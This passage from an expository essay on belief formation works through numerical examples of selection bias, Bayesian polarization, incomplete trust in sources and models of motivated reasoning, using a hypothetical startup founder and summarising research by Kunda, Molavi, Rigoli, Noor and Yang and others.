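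A founder who knows how strongly the filter favors successes can easily correct for it. The odds of success among speakers are 4 to 1. Successful founders are 16 times as likely to speak as failed ones, so dividing by 16 gives overall odds of 1 to 4, or a 20% chance of success. But the founder can't learn the factor of 16 from the talks alone, because the people who could reveal it are not among the speakers.

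The experiment by Lifchits and colleagues on graduate and dropout founders showed how far a skewed sample can shift people's judgments. But its participants knew the examples were one-sided, so their error came partly from how they processed the information. Limited information is more clearly the cause when a founder has never wondered who gets invited to speak.

People can also form biased beliefs by reasoning soundly from a skewed sample of evidence. Tappin and Gadsby (2019), in *Biased Belief in the Bayesian Brain*, point out that a mind could combine new information with its prior beliefs in a roughly Bayesian way and still gather that information in a very un-Bayesian way, without correcting for the skew. For example, a founder might go only to cheerful talks because gloomy ones are unpleasant. Even if she counted the successes correctly, she would overestimate her chances, because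 her wish to succeed had biased the sample.

### Two doctors and the same two tests

With so little evidence, people with different priors unsurprisingly go on disagreeing. More surprisingly, the beliefs of sound reasoners can move further apart after they see the same evidence, as *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) shows using a problem in medical diagnosis.

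A patient has one of four diseases. A1 and A2 are type A, B1 and B2 are type B, and the treatment depends only on the type. A test indicates the true disease 70% of the time and each of the other three 10% of the time. The doctors run it twice, with independent errors, and get A1 once and B1 once.

Dr. Baker leans towards type B. With invented priors, the calculation is:

| Disease | Prior | Probability of both results | Prior × probability | Posterior |
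|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.05 | 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 | 0.0035 | 0.07 |
| A2 | 0.30 | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 0.0030 | 0.06 |
| B1 | 0.60 | 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 | 0.0420 | 0.86 |
| B2 | 0.05 | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 0.0005 | 0.01 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.0490 | 1.00 |

Baker's belief in type A was 0.05 + 0.30 = 0.35. It is now (0.0035 + 0.0030) / 0.0490 = 0.13.

Dr. Abbott has these priors in reverse: 0.60 for A1, 0.05 for A2, 0.05 for B1 and 0.30 for B2. Abbott's belief in type A therefore rises from 0.65 to (0.0420 + 0.0005) / 0.0490 = 0.87. The gap between the two doctors' beliefs in type A has grown from 30 to 73 percentage points.

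At least one of the results must be wrong. Baker thinks A1 is rare, so the A1 result is probably the mistake, which leaves the B1 result as evidence for type B. The results also count against A2, which neither test named and which was Baker's main reason for thinking the disease might be type A. Abbott reasons in the same way, with the types swapped. For Baker, the two results are about 3.5 times more probable under type B than under type A, and for Abbott they are about 3.5 times more probable under type A. They agree about the accuracy of the test but disagree about how common the diseases within each type are, and that changes what the results imply about the type.

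Either result alone would have moved both doctors' beliefs in the same direction. The A1 result would have raised their belief in type A, Baker's from 35% to 50% and Abbott's from 65% to 92%, and the B1 result would have lowered both. If the results had been A2 and B2 instead, Baker's belief would have risen to 69% and Abbott's would have fallen to 31%, so they would have swapped sides.

If each type contained only one disease, the doctors would have shared a single likelihood ratio, and any evidence would have moved their beliefs in the same direction. Sound reasoners who agree on how the evidence arises can polarize only if they disagree about some further fact, besides the hypothesis in dispute, that affects the evidence. To see how unusual the diagnosis case is, Jern and colleagues took three kinds of problem with such a further fact and assigned the probabilities at random. Beliefs diverged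 in 5% to 12% of the trials.

Jern and colleagues tested whether people reason like the two doctors. They showed 417 people how common each disease was, asked which type the patient had, and asked again after two conflicting test results. Some saw results that should have made them more certain. In a control group, the tests named only the type, so the results should have cancelled out. When the researchers also asked which test was more likely to be right, 43% of the first group became more certain, compared with 22% of the control group. Without that prompt, the most common reaction in the first group was to become less certain. The priors influenced people in the direction the calculation predicts, but most people did not respond as they should have according to it.

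The derivation has another limit. Before a single test, Baker can list what might happen:

| Result | Chance, by Baker's priors | Belief in type A afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 13% | 50% |
| A2 | 28% | 77% |
| B1 | 46% | 8% |
| B2 | 13% | 27% |

The average of Baker's possible final beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, is 35%, the same as Baker's starting belief. This holds for any Bayesian and is known as the martingale property. A Bayesian cannot expect, on average, to become more confident, because anyone who expected that should already have raised their confidence.

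Real polarization is often predictable. A student who leaves a conservative town for a liberal university may have a good idea which way their politics will drift. The philosopher Kevin Dorst argues in *Rational Polarization* that, on standard Bayesian assumptions, such predictable polarization must be irrational, whatever people's background beliefs are. He names the analysis by Jern and colleagues as one that this argument affects. Dorst thinks predictable polarization can be rational, but accepts that defending this view means giving up some of those assumptions. The example of the two doctors shows that sound reasoners can diverge, but not that people who could predict their own drift were reasoning soundly.

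### Doubting the source

Outside medicine, the further fact that people disagree about is often whether whoever supplies the evidence is honest or competent. *Resource-rational belief revision can mitigate as well as amplify polarization* (Gelpí, León-Villagrá and colleagues), which reused the diagnosis task, gives the example of a scientific study that supports vaccines. One would expect such a study if vaccines are safe and scientists are honest, but also if vaccines are unsafe and scientists manipulate their data to hide it.

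For example, suppose that an honest study supports a safe vaccine 80% of the time and an unsafe one 10% of the time, and that manipulators always report support.

| Possibility | Truster, before | Truster, after | Sceptic, before | Sceptic, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, honest scientists | 70% | 88% | 30% | 27% |
| Unsafe, honest scientists | 25% | 4% | 5% | 1% |
| Unsafe, manipulated data | 5% | 8% | 65% | 73% |

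The sceptic becomes slightly less confident that the vaccine is safe after reading a study that supports its safety, and learns mostly about the scientists. If the scientists are honest, this is a bad result, but the sceptic has updated correctly. The problem comes from the 65% figure, and the calculation doesn't show whether the sceptic got it from experience, from other people's lies or from a wish to believe it.

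Jern and colleagues use distrust of experts to reinterpret the best-known experiment on polarization. In 1979 Lord, Ross and Lepper had supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two invented studies, one finding that it deters crime and the other that it does not. Both sides became more convinced of their original views. Jern and colleagues imagine a supporter who is 80% sure that the penalty deters crime but thinks there is only a 20% chance that most experts agree. They assume that when the experts are wrong, their biases make a study equally likely to come out either way. Conflicting studies are then a sign that the experts are wrong, so the supporter's confidence in deterrence rises to 88%. For an opponent who is 80% sure that most experts believe in deterrence, confidence in it falls from 20% to 12%.

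The arithmetic is correct, but it requires both camps to think the experts are against them. Jern and colleagues claim only that the 1979 data don't rule this out.

### A model of incomplete trust

The economists Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, give a general model of such doubts. An agent hears an official account of how a source produces its messages, written σ. The agent believes this account with probability τ, the agent's trust, and otherwise believes an alternative account, ρ. Then the agent updates in the Bayesian way on the mixture:

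P(state | message) ∝ [τ × σ(message | state) + (1 − τ) × ρ(message | state)] × P(state)

The sign ∝ means that the results still need scaling so that they add up to 1.

Their example is a text message asking for money. A family member sends one with probability 2/3 when in need and 1/3 when not. For an acquaintance the probabilities are 0.0002 and 0.0001. The likelihood ratio is 2 in both cases, so a reader who trusts both messages completely should react to them identically. But a scammer asks for money every time. Suppose that the reader starts with 99% trust that the sender is genuine and a 20% belief that the person is in need:

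| Sender | Belief in need, complete trust | Belief in need, 99% trust | Trust after the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family member | 33% | 33% | 98% |
| Acquaintance | 33% | 20% | 1% |

The acquaintance's request is so improbable that a scam is by far the better explanation. Noor and Yang prove that if an agent meets all their other conditions for Bayesian updating but reacts differently to a rare message than to a common one with the same likelihood ratio, the agent must be updating with incomplete trust, according to the formula above. Several well-known models of non-Bayesian updating predict no such difference, so researchers can in principle tell a distrustful Bayesian from someone who follows one of those models.

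A distrustful Bayesian can show two familiar biases. Our founder, who puts the chance of success at 80%, hires a consultant who is said to be right 80% of the time, but thinks there is an even chance that the consultant is just guessing. A forecast of failure would lower a fully trusting founder's estimate to 50%, but it lowers this founder's only to 68%. Psychologists call such underreaction conservatism, and experiments have often found it. The founder's trust in the consultant also falls from 50% to 39%, whereas a forecast of success would have raised it to 58%. Rating a source more highly when it agrees with you looks like confirmation bias, but here it follows from Bayes' rule. It can still do harm, because if the consultant really is right 80% of the time, the founder has given good advice too little weight.

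Distrust of this kind can explain the death penalty experiment only if supporters and opponents distrust different things. Noor and Yang show that when a source reports once for each side, which way a person's belief moves depends on their trust and their alternative account, but not on their prior. Supporters and opponents with the same doubts would therefore move the same way.

### What a suitable prior can excuse

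A theorist with enough freedom to choose what people believed beforehand may be able to make any behaviour look rational. Jern and colleagues' analysis of Batson's 1975 experiment shows the danger. In the experiment, some Christians grew more devout after accepting a report that the New Testament was a fraud. Jern and colleagues suppose that these believers expected Christians to have their faith challenged if Jesus was the Son of God. The report was such a challenge, so in the model it confirms their faith, raising their confidence from 82% to 87%. But the model treats the report only as a challenge to faith and leaves out its content, even though these believers had accepted that the writers of the New Testament admitted to fraud.

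Tappin and Gadsby, who defend Bayesian accounts of belief, concede that a Bayesian model can fit almost any data if the theorist is free to choose the prior and the likelihoods. They conclude that much of the classic evidence on biased reasoning does not refute the claim that people are roughly Bayesian, and that fitting a Bayesian model to this evidence does not support the claim either. They suggest measuring both people's priors and how firmly they hold them, which would leave theorists with fewer assumptions to make.

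A theorem makes the worry precise. Molavi (2021), in *The Empirical Content of Bayesianism*, imagines a researcher with an unrealistically good view of a large group of people. They all start from the same prior, receive independent signals and update by the same rule, and the researcher sees everyone's exact beliefs before and after. The researcher does not see which signals people expected. Molavi counts the group as Bayesian if some set of expectations would make their changes of belief correct. The expectations may be wrong, as long as they do not treat signals that really occur as impossible or vanishingly unlikely. The theorem is that such expectations exist if and only if there is some constant c for which

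average posterior of D ≤ c × prior of D, for every event D

When there are finitely many possibilities, this condition requires only that people not come to believe in something to which they had given a probability of exactly zero. If they gave every possibility some chance, however small, any pattern of final beliefs is consistent with Bayesian updating.

In Molavi's example, everyone starts at 50% on a claim. Afterwards a quarter of them are at 80% and the rest are certain that it is true. Nobody's confidence has fallen, which seems to violate the martingale property. But that property concerns what people *expected*, and they may have expected this:

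| Signal | Chance people gave it | Belief after it | How often it came |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging | 31.25% | 80% | 25% |
| Proof that the claim is true | 25% | 100% | 75% |
| Proof that the claim is false | 43.75% | 0% | Never |

People's final beliefs average 50%, as they should, when weighted by the probabilities they assigned beforehand. The proof of the theorem likewise adds a signal that people thought possible but that never arrived.

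Stronger assumptions allow stricter tests. If people know how often each signal occurs, their average posterior must equal their prior, but in the example the average is 95% and the prior is 50%. If they know only which signals can occur, the prior must lie between the lowest and highest posteriors, but here those are 80% and 100%. Even without these assumptions, some patterns fail when the quantity has no upper limit, as with a company's future sales. Molavi (2025), in *Misspecified Bayesianism*, a later version of the work, shows that people's final beliefs then cannot have heavier tails than their prior, which roughly means that they cannot give far more weight to extreme values than they did at the start.

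The theorem applies when a researcher sees only the signals that occurred. Jern and colleagues describe a gambler who grows surer that a roulette wheel favours red whether the next spin is red, black or green. No prior makes this updating rational, because the three outcomes cover every possible signal, so there is no unobserved signal that could have lowered the gambler's confidence. Asking people beforehand how they expect their beliefs to change can also reveal irrationality. The martingale property requires a person's expected future belief to equal their current one, so anyone who expects their belief to move in a particular direction violates it.

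Noor and Yang respond to the problem by limiting which doubts about a source can be used to explain behaviour as rational. They require "a plausible story" for why someone would believe that a source works differently from the official account, and they want the story's implications for other data made explicit. In their model, the person's trust and alternative account must stay the same over a range of sources, so a researcher can estimate them from some messages and predict the reaction to others. Doubts then cannot explain some behaviour. For example, a Bayesian with fixed doubts cannot react more strongly to a message just because it is rarer, whatever the source. The restriction is a limitation because real doubts do vary. For example, a sensible buyer's suspicions vary with the product because a dishonest seller changes the lie to suit it.

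Suppose the founder's confidence in success rises to 94% when the consultant forecasts success but falls only to 73% when the consultant forecasts failure. This looks like wishful thinking, but the formula gives exactly the same numbers for a founder who thinks there is a 50% chance that the consultant forecasts failure for everyone. A founder who really believes that should discount the consultant's forecasts of failure for other companies just as much.

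## Errors that come from motivation

Suppose a founder accepts a consultant's forecasts of failure for every other company and dismisses only the forecast for their own. A wish to succeed can explain this, whereas general distrust of consultants cannot. But a wish is not enough to produce a belief, since many people would like to be able to fly and hardly any think they can. A motivational explanation has to account for how a wish turns into a belief and why it so often doesn't.

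### Building a case for the welcome answer

The psychologist Ziva Kunda proposed in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) that directional motives, or desires to reach a particular conclusion, act through ordinary reasoning. People try to build a case for the conclusion they want that would persuade a dispassionate observer. They search their memory for facts and rules of inference that support it, and they accept it only if they find enough of them. They feel objective because they do not notice that they would have remembered other facts if they had wanted another answer.

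In an experiment by Kunda and a colleague, people saw a man get a perfect score on history questions. Some expected to be his partner in a trivia game, and others expected to play against him. The partners rated his knowledge more highly than the opponents did. Compared with the partners, the opponents thought luck played a larger part and expected the average student to score higher, both of which make a perfect score less impressive. But even the opponents rated him above average. The assignment to sides was random, so differences in prior beliefs are unlikely to explain the results.

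Sports fans show the same limit. Supporters of a losing team lose some of their faith in it, but recover it if someone reminds them of a fluke that may have decided the game. People also seem to need information that can support the belief they want. Several experiments had found that people like someone more when they expect to date them, but this effect did not appear in men who knew little about a woman beyond her taste in things like food and colours. Kunda suggests that these men had nothing on which to base a favourable impression, although her explanation relies on a comparison between studies that may have differed in other ways.

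Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, treat accuracy and directional motives as separate, so a person can have both at full strength. For example, a founder with savings at stake badly wants both to be right and to get good news. Kunda suspected that such a person might be more biased than someone with little to lose, because harder thinking produces better justifications, but in 1990 nobody had seriously tested this.

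### From avoiding facts to stopping early

The easiest way to protect a belief is to avoid anything that might change it. Hyland and Albarracin (2025), in *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds*, cite an experiment in which people choosing political content online spent more time on content that matched their views, regardless of the quality of the source. Avoidance preserves optimism more easily than it creates it. A founder who estimates a 20% chance of success and never opens a market report stays at 20%. Only selective avoidance, such as going to nothing but optimistic talks, could raise that estimate to 80%.

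People can also remember selectively. Kunda and two colleagues led people to see either introversion or extraversion as desirable, then asked them to recall their own past behaviour. Those led to value introversion recalled more introverted episodes, and in another study they recalled them faster. Recall speed is harder to fake than a list of memories, which someone could choose just to make a good impression. The effect was again limited, since extraverts still saw themselves as considerably more extraverted than introverts did, whichever trait the researchers had praised.

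When people do notice unwelcome evidence, they may examine it more critically than welcome evidence. Kunda gave people an article claiming that caffeine endangers women's health. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. Men showed no such difference, although they presumably had similar prior beliefs about caffeine. Women showed it only when the article described the risk as serious.

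Scrutinizing unwelcome evidence more harshly can badly distort a belief even if every criticism is correct. Suppose the founder has ten encouraging reports and ten discouraging ones, each with a likelihood ratio of 2 in its own direction. A careful search would find a fatal flaw in half of all reports, but the founder searches only the discouraging ones and throws out five. The remaining ten encouraging and five discouraging reports multiply the odds of success by 2⁵, or 32, which raises the founder's estimate from 20% to 89%. The error comes from not checking the encouraging reports, half of which also have fatal flaws.

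Appeals to fairness do little against this, perhaps because the founder already feels fair. In follow-up work to the death penalty experiment, telling people to be objective did not reduce their bias, but asking them to consider how they would have judged a study if it had found the opposite eliminated it. Knowledge is not much protection either. Carter and McKenna's *Skepticism Motivated* describes research by Taber and Lodge in which people who knew more about politics were more likely to judge arguments by their political beliefs. Taber and Lodge suggest that knowledge makes people better at finding flaws in conclusions they dislike.

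Finally, a person can stop looking once the answer is pleasant. The psychologist Arie Kruglanski calls this "freezing", and holds that motives mostly affect when reasoning stops. Suppose half of all customers like the founder's product. The founder interviews up to three of them, but stops as soon as favourable interviews outnumber the rest. Half of all founders who do this stop after one favourable interview. Averaged over all of them, the share of favourable interviews is 67%.

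Exact Bayesian updating would prevent this error. Founders who stop early because their results are good have little evidence, and those who continue and end with poor results have more, so weighting the evidence correctly leaves the average belief equal to the prior. The founder's mistake is to treat the share in a tiny sample as the share in the market. Stopping early therefore biases only someone who already handles evidence imperfectly.

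Motives sometimes improve reasoning. In a well-known puzzle, a witness reports that the cab in a hit-and-run accident was green, and most people ignore how common green cabs are when they estimate the probability that the cab was green. When Ginossar and Trope asked participants to answer as though they were the green cab company's lawyer, participants used this base rate and gave much lower estimates when green cabs were rare. Kunda points out that the participants may have searched for a convenient rule or may just have thought harder.

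It is unclear how much motivation contributes to these errors. Kunda raises the possibility that it only affects which hypothesis people consider, and that the error then comes from an ordinary fault in processing, the tendency to look for evidence in favour of any hypothesis. On this view, a founder who wants to succeed asks "Will my company succeed?" and then looks for reasons why it would. In one experiment, people read about someone they had no stake in, and days later judged whether that person suited a particular job. They recalled more extraverted behaviour if the job called for an extravert, and more introverted behaviour if it called for an introvert.

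### The motive as an extra piece of evidence

The simplest formal model adds one term to Bayesian updating:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio + motive term

Thaler (2022), in *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning*, writes the motive term as φ × [m(H) − m(not H)], where m measures how strongly the person is motivated to believe each possibility and φ measures how susceptible the person is to such motives. If φ is zero, the person is an ordinary Bayesian.

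For the founder, the prior odds of success are 1 to 9, and the early contract has a likelihood ratio of 2.25. In natural logarithms these are about −2.2 and 0.8, which add up to −1.4, or a 20% probability of success. Adding a motive term of 2.8 brings the total to 1.4, or 80%. The founder therefore behaves as if they had received another piece of evidence that was 16 times more probable for a future success than for a future failure. An observer cannot tell from the 80% alone whether that evidence was imaginary.

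A wish of fixed strength changes some beliefs much more than others. Here is the effect of a motive term half as large, which multiplies the odds by 4:

| Belief the evidence supports | Belief with the motive term |
|---|---|
| 1% | 4% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 50% | 80% |
| 99% | 99.7% |

This partly captures Kunda's limit, since the wish has little effect when the evidence is strong. But the formula doesn't represent a person looking for a justification and failing to find one, so a large enough motive term would make anyone believe anything.

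The effect of a motive also depends on whether it counts once or with every new piece of evidence. Suppose each bad quarter should halve the odds the founder gives to success. If the founder's wish to succeed multiplies those odds by 16 once, four bad quarters cancel its effect. If the wish instead doubles the odds at every update, it cancels each bad quarter, and the founder can go through ten years of them without losing any confidence.

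Even a tiny motive can have a large effect on people who like to settle on a single explanation. Qiao (2026) tested this in *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs*. A computer picked one of two carts, each holding an Urn X and an Urn Y, and then drew a coloured ball from one of the urns. Participants saw the ball's colour and judged the chance that it came from an Urn X. In some rounds, they earned more if the ball had come from an Urn X.

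An invented example shows why the choice of explanation matters. A purple ball has been drawn from either Urn X or Urn Y, on either Cart A or Cart B, and both urns and both carts were equally likely beforehand. In Cart A, 70% of the balls in Urn X and 30% of those in Urn Y are purple. In Cart B, the figures are 30% and 72%. A purple ball is slightly more probable with Cart B (51%) than with Cart A (50%), so someone who settles on the better-fitting cart chooses Cart B and puts the chance of Urn X at 29%. Now suppose that this person wants the ball to have come from Urn X, and that this makes purple balls from Urn X seem a tenth more probable than they are. Cart A then appears to fit better, so the person switches to it and puts the chance of Urn X at 72%. The same distortion moves the estimate of someone who averages over both carts only from 50% to 52%.

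In the experiment, the higher payment raised belief in Urn X by 1.7 percentage points overall. It raised belief by 8.4 points among the roughly 17% of participants whom Qiao classified as picking the best-fitting cart, and by 0.5 points among the majority who averaged. This fits the idea of switching explanations. The most specific test was whether switching was most common when the two carts fit almost equally well, as it should be. The estimates were in that direction, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the test was inconclusive.

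### Belief as an unconscious decision

The motive term says nothing about why a belief would be worth having. Rigoli (2026), in *Bayes or Pascal?*, starts from that question and treats a belief as an unconscious decision. In the first stage of his model, the mind computes an ordinary posterior. In the second, it calculates the expected value of accepting each hypothesis:

V(accept A) = Σ V(accept A, when H is true) × P(H | evidence)

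The person then consciously believes the hypothesis with the highest total. With invented values for the founder:

| | Company succeeds (20%) | Company fails (80%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept "it will succeed" | 10 | 4 | 5.2 |
| Accept "it will fail" | 0 | 6 | 4.8 |

Doubting a company that would have succeeded leaves the founder 10 units worse off than believing in it, while believing in one that fails leaves the founder only 2 units worse off than doubting it. The founder therefore believes in success whenever the posterior probability of success is above about 17%. A stronger accuracy motive can reverse this belief. If being right is worth 5 units more in both cases and the posterior is 20%, the expected payoff is 6.2 for believing in success and 8.8 for expecting failure, so the founder expects failure.

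In this model, the founder's belief depends on the consequences of holding it, and wanting the company to succeed makes no difference. If success would bring the founder 100 extra units regardless of what the founder had believed, both totals rise by 20 and their order stays the same. Rigoli sees this as an advantage, because reviews have found mixed evidence that people overrate the probability of whatever they want, and somewhat more consistent evidence that their estimates are affected when one kind of error would have worse consequences than the other.

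His main example of such evidence is a study by Harris and colleagues about an orchard with some deadly apples. People estimated the probability that a child picking apples there would pick one of them. They gave higher estimates when told that the father would hear their judgement and could put up a fence than when told he could do nothing.

The result could also mean that people were warning the father. Someone who privately thinks the chance is 5% might well say 15% to a parent who is deciding about a fence. The same doubt applies to the whole model. Its formula is the same one used to decide whether to take an umbrella on a walk, and people often take umbrellas without believing that it will rain. The founder's values could equally well be reasons to *act* as if the company will succeed, while still thinking that it probably won't.

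Rigoli rules this out by defining a belief as a conscious state of accepting a hypothesis, and by saying that the winning hypothesis becomes the person's conscious belief. But the equations would be the same if the winning hypothesis were only what the person chose to say in public. Telling the difference requires knowing which probability the founder uses for private bets and as the prior for the next update. If it is still 20%, the founder is only pretending to believe the hypothesis. The model has no equation that carries the accepted belief into later bets or updates.

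Rigoli considers someone who will receive a billion dollars for believing that Vladimir Putin is president of the United States. He replies that the value of money levels off, so even a huge reward has a limited effect and the evidence still matters. This reply does not work, because a limited reward can still outweigh any evidence. Suppose values cannot exceed 10 and being right is worth 6. The believer receives close to 10 whether or not the belief is true, so accepting it has the higher value however improbable it is. Rejecting it would have the higher value only if being right were worth more than a billion dollars. Almost anyone would *say* it for the money, but hardly anyone could believe it. We would expect this if the formula described acting and Kunda's limit applied to believing.

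A further problem is that Rigoli measures confidence as the gap between the two best totals, which is 0.4 for the founder. If everything at stake were ten times as valuable, the gap would be 4, even though the evidence would be no better. Neither number is a probability, so the model cannot explain why the founder's estimate is 80% rather than 55%.

Rigoli compares his model to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. Pascal was giving advice, whereas Rigoli suggests that people already form beliefs this way without noticing. Pascal recognized that some readers might accept the argument and still be unable to believe. He advised them to act as if they believed, by taking holy water and having masses said, until belief came.

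### Comfort and confidence

Economists have also built models in which people gain from their beliefs, but disagree about what the gain is. In Brunnermeier and Parker's model, which Qiao summarizes, people enjoy looking forward to good things. The best belief balances that pleasure against the harm from the bad decisions the belief leads to.

In the original example, the founder chooses between a job worth 40 and a company with a 20% chance of paying 100. If *a* is the weight on anticipation, a realistic founder keeps the job and looks forward to it, for a total of 40 + 40a. A founder who is certain of success quits, for a total of 20 + 100a, which is better if *a* is more than a third. Moderate optimism is never best here. A founder who believes the chance is 50% also quits but gets only 20 + 50a, because after quitting, more optimism adds anticipation without lowering the expected payoff.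 Certainty would therefore suit the third of business owners in the 1988 survey who put their odds at ten out of ten, although real owners have further decisions to make, and certainty could make those worse too.

Other economic models assume that beliefs are useful because they affect what people do, how they see themselves, or whom they can persuade. In these models, confidence helps the founder by leading to longer hours or a better pitch. Thaler favours these models, having found that news about people's political party or their own performance distorted their judgement, while merely pleasant news, such as a high survival rate for children with leukaemia, did not.

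Comfort and self-image are hard to separate in practice. A coffee drinker who dismisses a study on the harms of coffee might be protecting a daily pleasure, but Hutmacher and colleagues note that being a coffee drinker may also be part of that person's self-image. They think the importance of a belief to a person's identity best predicts how much motivated reasoning to expect, but leave open whether motivated reasoning always requires it. A small effect appeared with Qiao's urns even though they had no bearing on anyone's identity.

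### When a false belief pays

An overconfident founder may work harder and pitch better, so an epistemically irrational belief can be instrumentally rational to hold. Suppose success is worth 100, failure is worth nothing, and overconfidence raises the chance of success from 20% to 30%. For a founder who has already quit a job and cannot go back, overconfidence raises the expected payoff from 20 to 30. But if overconfidence leads a founder to quit a job worth 40, the expected payoff falls from 40 to 30.

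The case for useful illusions is therefore much stronger after a decision than before it. This fits the idea that business owners talk up their prospects once they have committed themselves. Kunda similarly accepts that illusions may be good for mental health as long as no important action depends on them, but warns that people who play down early signs of skin cancer may die as a result.

One objection is that nobody can apply this line deliberately. The founder would have to know the true odds to tell whether an illusion will help, and someone who knows the true odds no longer has the illusion. Rigoli's model avoids this problem by leaving the calculation to an unconscious stage that has access to the true odds. But the defence then depends on whether the unconscious values match the person's real interests, and they may not. In his example, a woman called Sally rejects climate change because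 her friends would laugh at her for accepting it.

Illusions that help with one decision also affect others. A founder whose confidence improves a pitch may, because of that confidence, remortgage the house or advise an employee to turn down a safer job. It would be better to get the benefits without the belief, by working hard and speaking confidently while privately expecting to fail, but whether people can do this is an empirical question. A commenter on the forum post *Why Motivated Reasoning?* says that some "delusional confidence" helps a person commit to one of two nearly equal options, and that refusing it has meant more time in decision paralysis. A coin toss would also settle such a choice, but it might not help the person persist through difficult months afterwards.

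A follow-up to the post adds, partly as a joke, that a motivated reasoner would like to conclude that "motivated reasoning is secretly rational". This is a reason to check the argument carefully but does not refute it.

Carter and McKenna make a different objection, which applies even when a motivated belief is true. They describe Tim, a student who grows up among people who respect climate science. Tim believes that human activity is warming the planet, and he has excellent evidence for it. But he accepts the evidence only because the people around him approve of it, and in another household he would have denied it. Philosophers distinguish between having good reasons for a belief and basing the belief on them. Tim has good reasons, but Carter and McKenna argue that he does not properly base his belief on them, so it is unjustified. If they are right, a founder who says 80% out of hope is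 at fault even if the evidence happens to support 80%. This objection is compatible with the instrumental defence, which does not depend on useful beliefs being justified, but it implies that good results cannot make a belief justified.

### Persuading other people

The most popular evolutionary explanation of motivated reasoning is that it helps people persuade others. As Rigoli summarizes it, people who believe their own falsehoods don't risk giving themselves away as liars do. Others may also punish them less if the truth comes out, because they meant no harm. Natural selection would then favour people who deceived themselves before deceiving others. This would explain why the founder cannot simply fake confidence in front of investors.

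*Why Motivated Reasoning?* argues that the benefit of persuading others explains only a minority of everyday cases of self-deception. Someone playing the game *Civilization* at 10 pm, when they should go to bed, decides that this turn is a bad place to stop and that half an hour won't matter, even though there is nobody to persuade. In other cases there is an audience, but self-deception makes things worse, as when people insist they did nothing wrong although an apology would clearly serve them better. The post accepts that the explanation fits one example, in which a person stays talking for two hours instead of collecting their partner. Coming to believe this was justified may make it easier to convince the partner.

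The post instead proposes that people have two systems for evaluating plans: an old, short-sighted one that looks for whatever will feel good soon, and a newer one that considers the long term. Evolution has not had time to make them cooperate. The short-sighted system tries out thoughts until the long-term one accepts one, such as "this turn is a bad place to stop". Motivated reasoning would then be a harmful side effect of a useful new ability.

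One commenter objects that gamblers overrate their next lottery ticket even though this brings no obvious short-term reward, unless the belief itself feels good. Another thinks no special explanation is needed, because a brain that generally searches for thoughts that seem good will sometimes discover that it can avoid an unpleasant possibility by not thinking about it.

The counterexamples are weaker than they look, because a trait that evolved for one purpose can operate where it serves none. People enjoy sweet food that does them no good, but that does not refute the theory that the taste for sugar once helped them find calories. The post anticipates this reply and reasonably objects that nobody would have predicted the late-night game from the persuasion theory. Thaler's review of the literature does cite experiments suggesting that people come to believe what will help them win an argument.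 Persuasion is therefore probably one motive among several, which is a much weaker claim than that motivated reasoning exists for the sake of persuasion.

### When a motive sets the effort

Motives and limited processing can also act together. Hyland and Albarracin combine three quantities in one objective, which a person's new belief maximizes:

value of the belief + α × accuracy − λ × distance from the old belief

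Accuracy here means how well the belief explains the evidence, and α is its weight. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and λ is the cost of moving. If the value of the belief rises in a straight line with confidence, the best belief is:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + (α/λ) × log likelihood ratio + (motive ÷ λ)

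When α and λ are both 1, this is the motive-term model, and the founder ends at 80%. If λ is 2, the evidence and the wish each count for half as much, and the founder ends at 40%. Hyland and Albarracin have tested the idea only in simulations. Their model also penalises changing one's mind, however long that takes, so it cannot represent someone who gives up thinking early.

For that, the cost has to depend on time. Suppose that the founder chooses how many hours, n, to spend on a forecast so as to maximize:

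−(error after n hours) + w × (estimated chance of success after n hours) − c × n

The first term is accuracy, the second is the value of a hopeful belief, and the third is a penalty for time spent thinking. Error and the estimate are in percentage points. Each hour of thinking removes a fifth of the remaining error and adds 3 units to the penalty. In one case the founder's first impression is 80% and the right answer is 20%, and in the other case the two values are swapped.

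| Weight on hope, w | Facts worse than first impression | Facts better than first impression |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 hours, ends at 33% | 7 hours, ends at 67% |
| 0.5 | 4 hours, ends at 45% | 9 hours, ends at 72% |
| 0.8 | 0 hours, stays at 80% | 9 hours, ends at 72% |

In this example, the founder reads every fact correctly, and hope affects only how long they think. When the facts are bad, a weight of 0.5 on hope has the same effect as doubling the cost of an hour, so a hopeful founder and a tired one would behave the same way. When the facts are good, the hopeful founder keeps thinking, while the tired one again stops after four hours.

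The table assumes the founder has some idea where more thinking will lead, but by the martingale property a sound reasoner cannot expect the figures to lower the estimate. The motive must be triggered by a hint the founder has not counted as evidence, such as unease about an unopened spreadsheet.

Some tasks are so easy that lack of effort can hardly explain failure. Exley and Kessler (2024) studied one in *Motivated Errors*. In one of their experiments, as Quartz describes it, people chose between money for themselves and money for charity, and the choice involved adding zeros. They made more addition mistakes when a mistake gave them an excuse to keep the money. When they chose between two charities, adding zeros did not confuse them at all.

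Across three sets of experiments with 5,432 people, Exley and Kessler found that selfish motives could worsen or reduce more complicated errors. One of these errors was anchoring, which researchers usually attribute to processing. A fixed limit on processing would not vary with a person's interests. However, the results do not show that anyone believed the wrong sum. People may have known the answer and acted confused, a doubt that also applies to Rigoli's model.

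In *A Comment on "Motivated Errors" by Exley and Kessler (2024)*, Auer, Ulasik and Holzmeister reproduced every result exactly from the original data, though they criticized the poorly annotated code and ambiguous variable names. Their check confirms the calculations, but testing whether the effect replicates would require a study with new participants.

Hagenbach and Saucet (2025), in *Motivated Skepticism*, used a task that takes several steps of thought. One player knows a fact and decides how much of it to reveal, and the other has to work out what a vague message means. For example, suppose a consultant who wants to flatter a founder says only that the founder's business plan scored "at least 3 out of 10". If it had scored 9, the consultant would have said "at least 9". The same reasoning rules out every other score above 3, so the founder should conclude that the plan scored 3.

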